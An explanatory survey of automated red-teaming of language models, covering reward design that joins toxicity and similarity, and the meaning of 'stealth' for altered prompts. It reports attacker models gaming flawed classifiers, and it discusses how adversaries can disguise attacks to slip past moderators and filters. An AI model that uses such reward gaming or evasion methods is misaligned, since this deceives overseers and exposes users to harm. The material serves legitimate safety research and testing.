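# Joint rewards for toxicity and similarity in attacks on language models

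## Searching for prompts that make a model answer toxically

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Much of the red teaming of language models is now automated. One program writes prompts, a language model answers them, and another program scores how toxic each answer is. The first program then uses the scores to guide its next prompts. "Toxic" usually means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a conversation.

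Some of these tests start from an existing prompt, called the reference prompt, such as a user's ordinary question or an entry in a dataset. An attacker, which is a program and often another language model, rewrites it into an altered prompt. The language model under test, called the target model, answers the altered prompt. The toxicity term (T) scores how toxic the answer is, and the similarity term (S) scores how close the altered prompt is to the reference prompt. A joint reward combines the two scores into a single number, which the attacker tries to increase.

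The search must find prompts that draw more toxic answers while staying close to the reference prompt, and these goals usually conflict. The closest prompt is the reference prompt itself, which the target model probably handles well, and the prompts that draw the most toxic answers may look nothing like it.

### One round of the search

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, describe the basic loop in four steps. The attacker writes a prompt, and the target model responds. A toxicity classifier then estimates the probability that the response is toxic. The attacker changes based on that probability, and the loop repeats. Their attacker writes its prompts from scratch. An attacker given a reference prompt rewrites it instead, and the score must also reflect how much the rewrite differs from the original.

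In an example with invented numbers, the reference prompt is "What should I say to a colleague who is always late?", and the target model's answer has a toxicity score of T = 0.03. The attacker tries "What would you say to a colleague who is always late?" The answer is a little sharper, with T = 0.15, and the prompt's similarity to the reference is S = 0.97. The attacker also tries "Write a note to the colleague who is late again", which gets T = 0.40 and S = 0.70. Which prompt is better depends on how the reward combines T and S. If toxicity counts for most of the reward, the second prompt wins and the next round builds on it. If the reward requires high similarity, the attacker discards the second prompt.

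The toxicity score is also less reliable than it looks, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and the same prompt can draw a mild answer one time and a toxic one the next. Shelar and Desell (2025), in *ToxSearch*, score each prompt on a single response. Suppose that 50 altered prompts each draw a toxic answer one time in twenty. The chance that at least one of them looks like a success is then about 92%, and the search will keep that prompt. Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, had their target models always pick the likeliest next word. This removes the randomness from the score, though many deployed chatbots do not run that way.

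The toxicity of an answer depends on the model as well as the prompt, so prompts found by a search on one model carry over only partly to others. When Shelar and Desell took the best prompts from a search on Llama 3.1 8B and gave them to other models, toxicity dropped by roughly half on most of them.

### Two ways to use the score

In reinforcement learning the attacker is itself a language model, and the score changes its weights. Each training step makes high-scoring prompts more probable and low-scoring prompts less so. With nothing else in the objective, the attacker can slide into gibberish that happens to score well, so researchers commonly subtract a penalty. Yun and colleagues write the objective as

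expected toxicity − β × KL(attacker, starting model)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker's distribution of prompts has moved from that of the ordinary language model it started from, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The ideal attacker writes each prompt with a probability proportional to the starting model's probability for that prompt, multiplied by exp(toxicity/β). Suppose the starting model would write two prompts equally often, and their toxicity scores are 0.9 and 0.6. With β = 1, the ideal attacker writes the higher-scoring prompt about 1.35 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, it writes it about 20 times as often. A smaller β therefore produces an attacker that elicits more toxicity but uses a much narrower range of prompts. The KL penalty differs from the similarity term S because it keeps the attacker's language near ordinary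 language in general, while S keeps one altered prompt near one reference prompt. An attacker could satisfy the KL penalty perfectly with fluent questions on a completely different subject from the reference prompt.

Evolutionary search changes no weights. It keeps a set of prompts and makes new ones from those that score best. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale et al., 2025) describes a simple version called EvoTox. It starts from one seed prompt and asks a language model for several rewordings. The target model answers each rewording, and a toxicity detector gives each answer a score, which this literature calls fitness. The rewording with the highest score becomes the parent of the next generation unless it scores below the current parent. ToxSearch keeps a whole population of prompts and adds crossover, which combines two parent prompts into a new one. Early versions of ToxSearch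 with a fixed population size quickly converged on a single topic and could not find toxic responses.

EvoTox shows why an explicit similarity term might be useful. Each rewording stays close to its parent, but the fitness function contains only toxicity, so small changes can add up to a different question after ten generations without being measured. A similarity term that always compares rewordings with the original prompt would detect this drift.

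The methods also differ in how much effort they require. Training an attacker takes a lot of effort at the start, but Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that a trained attacker can then keep producing new prompts with little more. EvoTox needs no training, though it must repeat its whole search for every seed.

### Black-box access

Both methods can work with black-box access, where the attacker sends prompts and sees only the text of the target model's answers. Corbo and colleagues contrast this with white-box access, where the tester can read the model's architecture and weights, and with grey-box access, where the tester can see some internal quantities, such as the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), but not the weights. When they treated the model DeepSeek-V3 as a black box, they had to leave out one of the methods they were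 comparing because it requires token probabilities.

A white-box attacker can use gradients to calculate which changes to the prompt should raise the score. A black-box attacker has to test each change by querying the model, but the same search can run against a model on the tester's own machine or a commercial model behind an interface. Black-box search may also produce better sentences. Shelar and Desell note that gradient methods often yield unnatural strings of tokens. An attacker that asks a language model for rewordings mostly gets natural language. Outsiders also have black-box access, whether or not they mean well.

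### From any toxic answer to a nearby one

The trained attacker dates from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used one language model to write test questions for another. The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, built on DeepMind's Gopher model. Half a million questions from an attacker with no special training drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The best attacker trained by reinforcement learning drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the present line of attackers back to this work.

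The reward in that experiment was based only on harmfulness. Perez and colleagues added a KL penalty to the training loss to stop the attacker from settling on one high-scoring question. They found that weakening the penalty led to more offensive replies but less varied questions. 78% of the questions from their most successful attacker contained the same word.

*No Offense Taken* (2023), a smaller follow-up, shows the same trade-off. Its best attacker raised the share of offensive replies from 1.67% without training to 68.91%, while Self-BLEU, a measure of how much the test questions overlap with one another, rose from 37 to about 59. An earlier round of training on successful examples had already brought that attacker to 42% before reinforcement learning. The same reinforcement learning raised the share only from 3.71% to 4.15% when it started from a weak attacker. This one small experiment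 suggests that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies successes that the attacker already has.

Casper and colleagues used a reward that adds the classifier's confidence that the response is harmful to a diversity term. This term grows as the embeddings of the prompts in a batch, the lists of numbers by which a model represents texts, move apart. Against GPT-2-xl, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, attackers trained this way drew toxic completions 31% of the time on average over two runs, compared with under 1% when the model wrote unprompted. The threshold was lenient, since a toxicity probability of 0.1 was enough for a completion to count as toxic. Without the diversity term, the attacker's prompts consisted of little more than the words "would" and "you" repeated, and 0% of the completions were toxic.

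The 0% result is odd, because an attacker that collapses onto a successful trick should at least be successful, as the one from 2022 was. Perhaps the training got stuck. Or perhaps the repeated words scored well with the classifiers that supplied the reward, but not with the separate classifier that counted toxic completions afterwards. That would be reward gaming, a high score gained through a flaw in the measure. Another experiment in the same paper, which tried to draw false statements out of GPT-3, makes this plausible. When the reward was based on one ready-made dataset, the classifiers marked 95% of the responses as false, although the responses showed no apparent tendency to be untrue. Many were violent or nonsensical and made no claim that could be true or false. A search can therefore fail because it is too narrow or because its score no longer reflects the behaviour it is meant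 to measure, and the 0% result may involve both.

Attackers often settle on a narrow range of prompts, and this has been hard to prevent. Yun and colleagues argue that an attacker which only maximises toxicity will keep using a few easy kinds of prompt, and they found that even methods designed for variety tend to do this. They therefore retrain the target model at intervals to resist the prompts already found, which removes the reward for finding them again. Bullwinkel and colleagues still report that their attackers lose diversity during training, and that two recent fixes did not solve the problem. It also occurs in evolutionary search. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, sort prompts into separate "species" to preserve several kinds of attack, but the top prompts still became less varied in meaning in every configuration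 they tried.

Tying the search to given prompts is another way to get varied attacks. Nöther and colleagues require each altered prompt to stay within a set distance of its own reference prompt. An attacker that turns every reference prompt into the same question would break this rule nearly every time, so the range of topics comes from the dataset, where the tester can choose it. The attacker might still make the same small edit to a thousand different prompts, but the tester would at least learn which prompts the edit works on.

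### The auditor and the adversary

An auditor, who may be the model's developer or an outside tester, can use such a search to learn which ordinary requests are close to prompts that make the model fail. Perez and colleagues already wanted their test questions to be well-formed language, so that the failures would represent what users may run into. Nöther and colleagues argue that the closer the altered prompt is to the reference prompt, the more likely it is that a well-meaning user could stumble on the same behaviour. But closeness is only a proxy for that likelihood, because a prompt can differ from a common question by one odd word and still be one that nobody types.

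Failed searches are also useful to an auditor. When Nöther and colleagues ran their search on the model Vicuna-7b, topic by topic, it succeeded much more often on controversial and adult subjects than on self-harm, terrorism or privacy. A developer can use that to decide where to focus safety work first. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because a better attacker might have found something. Yun and colleagues also use successful prompts as training data to teach the target model to refuse.

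An adversary wants the toxic answer and does not want anyone to notice how it was obtained. Similarity helps hide the attack from a human reader or a particular filter. The adversary does not need a map of weak topics, or a success rate over many reference prompts as the auditor does, and can stop at the first prompt that works. Even a 2% success rate can be good enough for an adversary who can try a hundred times.

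Attackers can run the same search as developers, and Nöther and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that others could misuse their method to get around a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues give the usual reply, that developers have the advantage because they can run the search before release and hold the model back if the results are bad. That seems right, but the advantage depends on the developer actually running the search, and it is much smaller once the weights are public, because nobody can then recall the copies.

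## What stealth means, and when similarity provides it

An adversary who disguises an attack as a small change to an ordinary prompt wants the attack to be stealthy, or hard to notice. Researchers use the word in several ways. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, define stealth as how unlikely defence systems or human examiners are to detect an altered text and remove it. *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* (2023) scores it with automatic measures of fluency and similarity. Inserting rare words scored best on those measures, probably because it leaves most of the sentence unchanged. But a person might well notice a rare word, so a good score is weak evidence that human readers would miss the attack.

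Papers use "stealth" for at least four properties: closeness in meaning to the reference prompt, fluency, the absence of toxic wording, and going unnoticed by human readers. The similarity term (S) is meant to measure only closeness in meaning. Whether it also provides the others depends largely on the reference prompt.

### Four properties under one name

Closeness in meaning between two texts differs from closeness in appearance. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) sorts attacks by which of the two they aim for. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* with a line of Shakespeare. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" replaces only one word but makes the comparison much less flattering.

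The other properties depend only on the altered prompt. In *When Safety Detectors Aren't Enough*, Geng, Yi and colleagues (2025) distinguish toxic stealth (concealing toxic content) from linguistic stealth (natural wording). A list of forbidden words can detect toxic wording but not toxic meaning. *ToxiFrench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting toxicity in French, describes several kinds of toxicity that need no toxic words, including hateful claims in polite or seemingly kind language. Judges using the rating guide in *CausalDetox* (2026) score fluency regardless of content, because a toxic text can still be fluent.

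Whether human readers notice a change depends on who they are and what they expect. Morris and colleagues give the example "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?", which keeps the original meaning but would make many readers suspect that the line had been altered. They add that a sentence can pass in a kindergartner's homework but look suspicious in an academic paper. Testing this properly requires people, which is slow and expensive. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives that as the reason researchers use automatic measures instead.

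### Measuring fluency with perplexity

The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity. A language model reads the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens))

*Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, describes perplexity as the model's "surprise". A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

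Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The perplexity is about 2.8. If an odd word with a probability of 0.001 replaces the last token, the perplexity rises to about 11. In a twenty-token sentence that also starts at 2.8, the same replacement raises the perplexity only to about 3.7. One strange word can therefore have little effect on the perplexity of a long prompt, although a reader may still notice it.

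Predictable text is also not always good. In a small set of examples in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive passage had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest. Punctuation and length can also shift perplexity, according to *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026). Human writing is not especially predictable either. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), human text had a perplexity of 23.69 under GPT-2, compared with 9.03 for text from Mistral-7B. An attacker rewarded for the lowest possible perplexity could therefore produce prompts that are more predictable than what a person would type.

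Corbo and colleagues address this by looking for perplexity that is both low and close to that of human-validated text. They then asked 81 people to compare prompts for fluency, and the prompts from their toxicity search did about as well as the human-validated ones. This is a good check on fluency, but it doesn't test meaning. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out that a fluent sentence can still have the wrong meaning.

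### Prompts that have one property and lack another

Even a harmless sentence can have some of the four properties without the others. The reference prompt is again "What should I say to a colleague who is always late?"

| Altered prompt | Close in meaning? | Fluent? | Free of toxic wording? | Likely to go unnoticed by a person who sees only this prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which trains to the coast run on Sundays? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
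| Waht shuold I say to a collaegue who is alwyas late? | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| What could I tell a colleague who is never late? | No, the key fact is reversed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What should I say to my idiot colleague who is always late? | Mostly | Yes | No | Probably |

The question about trains would pass any test of fluency or toxic wording, and only comparing it with the reference prompt shows that the attacker has changed the subject. The misspelled copy keeps the subject, and a person understands it at once, but its perplexity is high because a language model assigns the misspelled words low probability.

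The prompt about the punctual colleague is harder for the similarity term to handle because it shares its topic and most of its words with the reference prompt. An automatic similarity score may therefore be high even though the prompt's meaning is reversed. A word filter might flag "idiot" in the last prompt, but a human reader would probably assume an annoyed office worker wrote it and not look further. A claim of stealth should therefore specify whether the attack is hard for a person or for a particular filter to notice.

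### What people notice

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people short reviews of films and businesses. Some reviews were untouched, and in others one of nine attacks had replaced words to fool a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked reviews and 21.4% of the untouched ones. The researchers had told them what computer-altered text was and asked them to look for it, so readers in ordinary life would probably notice less.

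The participants also compared altered reviews with the originals and rated how much of the meaning survived, from 1 to 4. Reviews altered by an attack called BAE averaged 1.7, and participants suspected 50.6% of them. Reviews altered by another attack, TextFooler, kept more of the meaning, averaging 2.47, but participants suspected more of them, 61.5%.

Clarity was a better predictor of suspicion. Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered reviews whose meaning they rated "not clear", and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". They suspected 44.6% of the altered reviews in which they saw grammatical errors, but 73.0% of those in which they saw none, perhaps because people expect human reviewers to make mistakes. A stealth reward that penalizes grammatical errors could therefore make altered text more suspicious, at least in casual writing like these reviews.

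Similarity can still help. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits, requiring among other things a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 between the vectors representing the original and altered texts. They also added a grammar checker. Judges guessing whether a film review was real or altered were right 69.2% of the time before these changes and 58.8% after, where pure guesswork would give 50%. But the attack then fooled the classifier on only 10.6% of the film reviews, down from 86.6%. Because the tighter similarity limits and the grammar checker were introduced together, it is unclear how much of the fall in the judges' accuracy came from similarity. The original texts were also ordinary film reviews, so staying close to them meant staying close to something that nobody would question.

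### Harmless and harmful reference prompts

A moderator or filter normally sees only the altered prompt, not the reference prompt. Similarity to the reference prompt therefore hides an attack only if the reference prompt itself would not be flagged.

If an attacker changes a few words of the question about the late colleague and keeps S at 0.97, the result is probably still an ordinary question about office life. A moderator who reads it in a log has no reason to question it, and a filter for toxic wording finds nothing unless the change happens to add a rude word. So when the reference prompt is harmless, requiring similarity usually keeps the altered prompt looking ordinary.

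Now suppose the reference prompt is "Write something cruel about my neighbour's singing", a mild stand-in for the requests in datasets of harmful prompts. The altered prompt "Write something really mean about how my neighbour sings" is very similar and asks for cruelty just as openly, so the similarity term has preserved the part that a moderator would object to.

With a harmful reference prompt, S therefore measures whether the altered prompt still asks for the same thing. This is useful, though not for stealth, because without it the attacker could swap the request for an easier one, such as "Quote a bad review of a singer", and get a toxic answer while the model still refuses the original request. The tester would then wrongly record the attack on the original request as a success.

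Preserving a prompt's intent can make an altered version easier to detect. For example, a filter might keep a list of known harmful requests and block any prompt whose similarity S to one of them is at least 0.85. If the reference prompt is on the list, the filter blocks an altered prompt with S = 0.95 and lets through one with S = 0.60. A reward for similarity then pulls the attacker towards prompts the filter blocks. If the reference prompt is harmless, it is not on the list, and the same reward keeps the attacker near prompts the filter accepts.

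When a dataset mixes harmless and harmful reference prompts, an average similarity of 0.9 does not mean the whole set is stealthy, because the average combines prompts that look innocent with prompts that openly ask for harm. Similarly, the distance limit that Nöther and colleagues place around each reference prompt conceals nothing when the reference prompt is already suspicious. A tester can avoid this confusion by reporting results for harmless and harmful reference prompts separately.

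### ANTHRO: separate scores for meaning and suspicion

ANTHRO, an attack that Le and colleagues introduced in 2022, alters toxic comments so that a classifier no longer flags them. It targets the classifier itself and involves no chatbot. ANTHRO uses misspellings that people actually wrote, collected from more than 18 million online texts, while TextBugger, the main attack it is compared with, generates typing errors by rule. The classifiers are now dated, but the human study is still useful because participants answered questions about meaning and suspicion in separate tasks.

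Le and colleagues took 200 toxic comments and kept those on which both attacks had fooled the classifier. They showed judges the original comment and the two altered versions. In one task the judges chose the version that better preserved the meaning, and in the other they chose the version that a human was more likely to have written. They could also say they were undecided. The judges were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and professional annotators. Le and colleagues also tested a combined attack that could use both kinds of misspelling. In the results, 0.5 means no preference and higher values favour the attack over TextBugger.

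| Attack compared with TextBugger | Meaning: crowd workers | Meaning: professionals | Human-likeness: crowd workers | Human-likeness: professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Combined attack | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Both attacks beat TextBugger on both questions. When TextBugger's misspellings were added, the crowd workers' score for meaning fell from 0.82 to 0.64, while their score for human-likeness hardly changed. A single "stealth" score would have obscured this difference. Le and colleagues suggest that a few convincing misspellings are enough to make a whole sentence look human, but one bad misspelling can damage its meaning.

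The degrees of freedom imply only about 40 to 50 observations behind each comparison. All the scores are relative to TextBugger, so a score of 0.70 for human-likeness does not mean that 70% of the comments went unnoticed. The abstract's claim of a 40% gain in stealthiness appears to come from comparing that same 0.70 with 0.5. The judges also saw the original comment next to the altered ones, while a moderator would not have the original for comparison.

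Judges who explained their choices said that ANTHRO's misspellings looked like real typing errors, and some relied on what they had seen in comments on Reddit or YouTube. But looking human is only part of going unnoticed, because a moderator who believes a person wrote the comment could still delete it for its readable insult. Newer language models with safety training still have trouble with misspellings that preserve a word's sound, as Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) report in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*.

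### ASTPrompter: likely prompts instead of similar ones

An attacker can also be trained to write ordinary-looking prompts without a similarity term in its reward. *ASTPrompter* (Hardy, Liu and colleagues, 2024) rewards the attacker for prompts to which the target model assigns high probability. The idea comes from adaptive stress testing, which engineers use on aircraft and self-driving cars to find the failures most likely to occur in normal operation. Such failures are more urgent than those that require a bizarre chain of events.

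Their target models continue a text instead of answering a user. The attacker receives a non-toxic piece of a Reddit conversation and adds to it, the target model continues, and the two alternate for three turns. The reward is

α × T(response) + ζ × T(prompt and response together) + γ × average log-probability of the prompt's tokens

Here α, ζ and γ are weights, and the log-probabilities come from the target model. The last average is the negative logarithm of the prompt's perplexity, so a less surprising prompt gets a higher reward.

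Hardy and colleagues report toxicity at 2 to 23 times the baseline rate, where the baseline uses an ordinary, untrained copy of the model as the attacker. Toxicity rose roughly tenfold for GPT-2, twelvefold for GPT-2 XL, 21-fold for TinyLlama and threefold for Llama 3.1 8B. These models are all small by current standards, and each result comes from a single training run. The prompts were about as predictable as the baseline's, or more so. For Llama 3.1 8B, the mean log perplexity corresponds to a perplexity of about 16, compared with 24 for the baseline and 135 for a set of human-written prompts meant to provoke toxic answers.

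Favoring likely prompts makes the responses much less toxic. When Hardy and colleagues removed the likelihood term in an experiment on GPT-2, the mean toxicity of the responses rose from 0.33 to 0.74, and the perplexity of the prompts rose from about 22 to 53.

A likely prompt may still be openly toxic. In the full version of that experiment, the toxicity of prompt and response together averaged 0.85, compared with 0.33 for the response alone, so much of the toxicity was probably in the attacker's own lines. The attacker regularly used profanity. When Hardy and colleagues stopped rewarding the combined toxicity of prompt and response, the toxicity of the responses fell to 0.05, close to the baseline of 0.035. The attacker seems to have depended on writing toxic text itself, which a human reader would notice immediately.

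How likely a prompt is also depends on whose probabilities are used. For a model that continues its own text, the model's own probabilities are a sensible choice, since it could produce a likely prompt unaided. But a chatbot's prompts come from users, and the human-written prompts in this experiment were much less predictable to the models than the models' own writing. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood differs from fluency. A reward for likelihood would favour the question about trains over the misspelled question about the late colleague, even though a good measure of meaning would rank them the other way round.

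## The toxicity term: what the classifier rewards

The toxicity term (T) usually comes from a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples which texts people call toxic. The classifier splits a new text into tokens, processes them together and produces one number, the logit, which can be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive. The sigmoid function then turns the logit into a probability between 0 and 1:

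p = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)), which is the same as logit = log(p / (1 − p))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88%, and a logit of −2 gives 12%.

This probability measures how sure the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so a mild but obvious insult can score higher than a veiled threat. It may also be inaccurate as a probability. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines Perspective, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that became the standard tool in this field. Perspective's scores assume that half of all texts are toxic, which is far from true of real collections, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of texts with that score are toxic.

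The labels also affect the score. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity is the usual one, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. But its labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone, so the classifier may give high scores to rude comments that would drive nobody away.

### Probability, logit or threshold

A tester can use the classifier's probability as the reward, or its logit, or a yes or no at some threshold. Two other versions take the logarithm of a probability. The table shows the reward each version gives the same answer.

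| Probability p | Logit | −log(1 − p) | log p | Yes/no at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | 0.11 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.92 | −0.51 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 6.91 | −0.001 | 1 |

Between the last two rows, the probability rises by only 0.009, while the logit rises by 2.31. A reward based on probability therefore barely increases once an answer is clearly toxic, whereas one based on the logit keeps growing. The logit reward can push the attacker towards extreme answers, and towards answers that score highly only because of the classifier's quirks.

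Perez and colleagues used −log(1 − p), and *No Offense Taken* used the same reward multiplied by three. −log(1 − p) behaves like the logit near 1 but is flat near 0. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, used log p, which behaves like the logit near 0 but is flat near 1. With log p, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds as much reward as a rise from 0.1 to 1. That should help against a target model that refuses almost everything, because a slightly less hopeless prompt still earns a noticeably higher reward. The sum of log p and −log(1 − p) is the logit.

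Under a yes/no reward, an answer with p = 0.02 and one with p = 0.49 both earn nothing, so the search cannot build on the second. Thresholds are more useful for reporting results. Nöther and colleagues, for example, count an attack as successful when the classifier's probability passes 50%. They report the average reward in logits but elsewhere describe the reward as a probability. Readers comparing average rewards between papers need to know which scale each paper uses.

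An evolutionary search that only selects the highest-scoring rewording will select the same one whether T is the logit or the probability, because the logit rises whenever the probability does. The choice matters when the search averages several scores or adds T to another term, such as a similarity score that never exceeds 1.

Suppose prompt A always draws an answer that the classifier gives a toxicity probability of p = 0.90, while prompt B draws answers with p = 0.999 half the time and p = 0.10 the other half. A scores higher on average p (0.90 to 0.55) and on average log p (−0.11 to −1.15), but B scores higher on average −log(1 − p) (3.51 to 2.30). So −log(1 − p) favours prompts that occasionally draw an extremely toxic answer, while log p favours prompts that work every time.

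### Scoring the response alone or with the prompt

If a user writes "Everyone in accounting is an idiot, right?" and the target model answers "Yes, I completely agree", the answer is an insult, but a classifier that sees only the answer cannot detect it. Perez and colleagues therefore trained their classifier to judge a reply using the conversation before it. They found that classifiers that don't use the conversation, such as Perspective, were not accurate enough. Lee and colleagues also score the prompt and response together, as do Yun and colleagues.

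Scoring the prompt and reply together lets the prompt's own words raise the score. If the prompt is "Why is my idiot colleague always late?" and the model answers "Perhaps her train is unreliable", a classifier that reacts to "idiot" rewards the attacker for its own rudeness. In the experiments by Perez and colleagues, the methods that drew more offensive replies also tended to write more offensive questions. Up to 19% of the questions from attackers trained by reinforcement learning were offensive, compared with 2.3% from the attacker without special training. Rude questions probably draw ruder replies, but a score for the pair cannot separate that effect from the rudeness of the question.

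Scoring only the response avoids this problem but misses the response's agreement with the insult about accounting. A tester can compute both scores and read the cases where they differ widely. Requiring the altered prompt to stay similar to the reference prompt helps less than one might expect, because a single rude word barely changes the similarity.

### Why one response is a noisy measure

A tester usually wants to know a prompt's expected toxicity, which is the average over all the answers the target model might give. Suppose a prompt draws an answer with T = 0.90 one time in five and an answer with T = 0.05 otherwise. Its expected toxicity is 0.22, but a single response gives either 0.05 or 0.90, and the standard deviation is 0.34, larger than the average itself. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many queries. Averaging five responses reduces it to 0.15, and averaging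 25 reduces it to 0.07.

Lee and colleagues average over five responses to compute the reward, and they note that this makes training compute-intensive. Scoring one response per prompt during the search and then testing only the best prompts many times would take less compute. The repeated tests need fresh responses, because a prompt may have been selected for a response that scored high by chance, and including that response would bias the average upwards.

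The way a tester summarises several responses can change the result a great deal. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, use three summaries:

- The toxic fraction is the share of responses that the classifier calls toxic.
- The toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 responses scores above 0.5.
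- The expected maximum toxicity is the average score of the worst of 25 responses.

For the example prompt, the toxic fraction is 20% and the expected maximum is 0.90. The toxicity probability, which is the chance of at least one toxic response, is 99.6% with 25 responses but would be 67% with five. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of responses per prompt.

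### Toxic but harmless, harmful but polite

Even a perfect average would measure toxicity, not harmfulness. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a complaint, and the target model answers, "The customer called the waiter a useless idiot, and the manager apologised." The answer only reports the insult and harms nobody, but a classifier may still give it a high toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective labelled counterspeech (replies that oppose hateful comments) as hateful. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, comes with a warning that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

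Suppose a user mentions chest pain and the model answers, "That's nothing to worry about, so please don't trouble your doctor." This answer could kill someone, but its friendly wording gives a toxicity classifier nothing to flag, so an attacker guided by T would discard the prompt that produced it.

A refusal can also score as toxic if it contains offensive words. If a user asks for an insult and the model answers, "I won't call your colleague a lazy, worthless idiot", a search on T may record the answer as a success. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity is only a proxy for harm, which is often subjective and depends on the social setting.

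A classifier can also miss toxicity that uses no toxic words, which researchers call implicit toxicity. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested five classifiers on responses of this kind from GPT-3.5. Three human annotators judged each response, and 57% of the responses counted as toxic. Perspective missed 97% of the toxic ones. The best of the five, the language model Davinci003 prompted to act as a classifier, missed 58%. Perspective missed only 14% of a set of openly offensive tweets.

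These models are old now, and the miss rates do not apply to ordinary answers because Wen and colleagues had asked for implicit toxicity. Better training data also helped. A small classifier trained on an existing set of conversations found 36% of GPT-3.5's toxic responses, while one also trained on 4,000 labelled examples of implicit toxicity found 82% of them and 79% of a second model's. But both models had also supplied the training examples, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of toxicity.

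A toxic answer that the classifier misses does more damage in a search than in a one-off test. If the attacker gets no reward for sarcastic, demeaning answers, it will move away from the prompts that draw them and towards prompts that draw swearing. The final set of prompts may then make swearing look like the target model's main fault, when the search favoured it only because the classifier rewarded it.

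### ARCA and the classifier its optimiser fooled

A classifier's errors matter more when a search looks for them. If a classifier wrongly gives a high score to one harmless answer in a thousand, a tester who checks a hundred ordinary answers will probably not notice. An attacker that tries a hundred thousand prompts may find many of these errors and learn to produce more.

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) encountered this in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, using a search method called ARCA. ARCA requires white-box access to the target model. It starts from random tokens and changes one token at a time, in the prompt or the output, until the target model continues the prompt with that output. In one task, they searched for non-toxic prompts with toxic continuations, with GPT-2 and GPT-J as target models.

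The obvious objective would have been the score of a neural toxicity classifier. Jones and colleagues left such classifiers out because the optimiser kept finding texts that fooled them without being what the researchers were looking for. They give no figure for how often this happened. Instead they ran a classifier on each token separately and added up the results:

sum of log(1 − p) over the prompt's tokens + sum of log p over the output's tokens

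Here p is the probability that a token is toxic on its own. A prompt counted as non-toxic if every token scored below 0.01, and an output counted as toxic if at least one token scored above 0.5. The optimiser can no longer gain from a strange combination of harmless tokens, because the score does not depend on how tokens are combined.

That also makes the score very crude. If "an" and "no" both have p = 0.01 and "idiot" has p = 0.98, then "an idiot" and "no idiot" both score −4.63, although one is an insult and the other is closer to a compliment. A demeaning sentence made of ordinary words scores low. Jones and colleagues gave up some accuracy on ordinary text for a score that was harder to exploit. That seems sensible when an optimiser will search millions of combinations, but it seems a poor choice for judging the finished results.

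### Refusals that scored as toxic

Lee and colleagues found a more specific failure when they compared two classifiers as rewards. One was a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, an older and fairly small language model. The other was Llama Guard, a larger model that Meta trained to judge whether prompts and responses are safe. They trained an attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat with RoBERTa's score as the reward, then used Llama Guard to check the prompts the attacker found.

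In all four of the paper's printed examples, Llama-2 refused the request but named the harmful act or ideology again in its refusal. RoBERTa gave these exchanges scores of 0.90, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.72, while Llama Guard gave them 0.01, 0.02, 0.00 and 0.01. The attacker had learned to write hateful requests that the target model refused, and its reward was almost as high as if the model had complied. Two other training methods had the same problem with the RoBERTa classifier.

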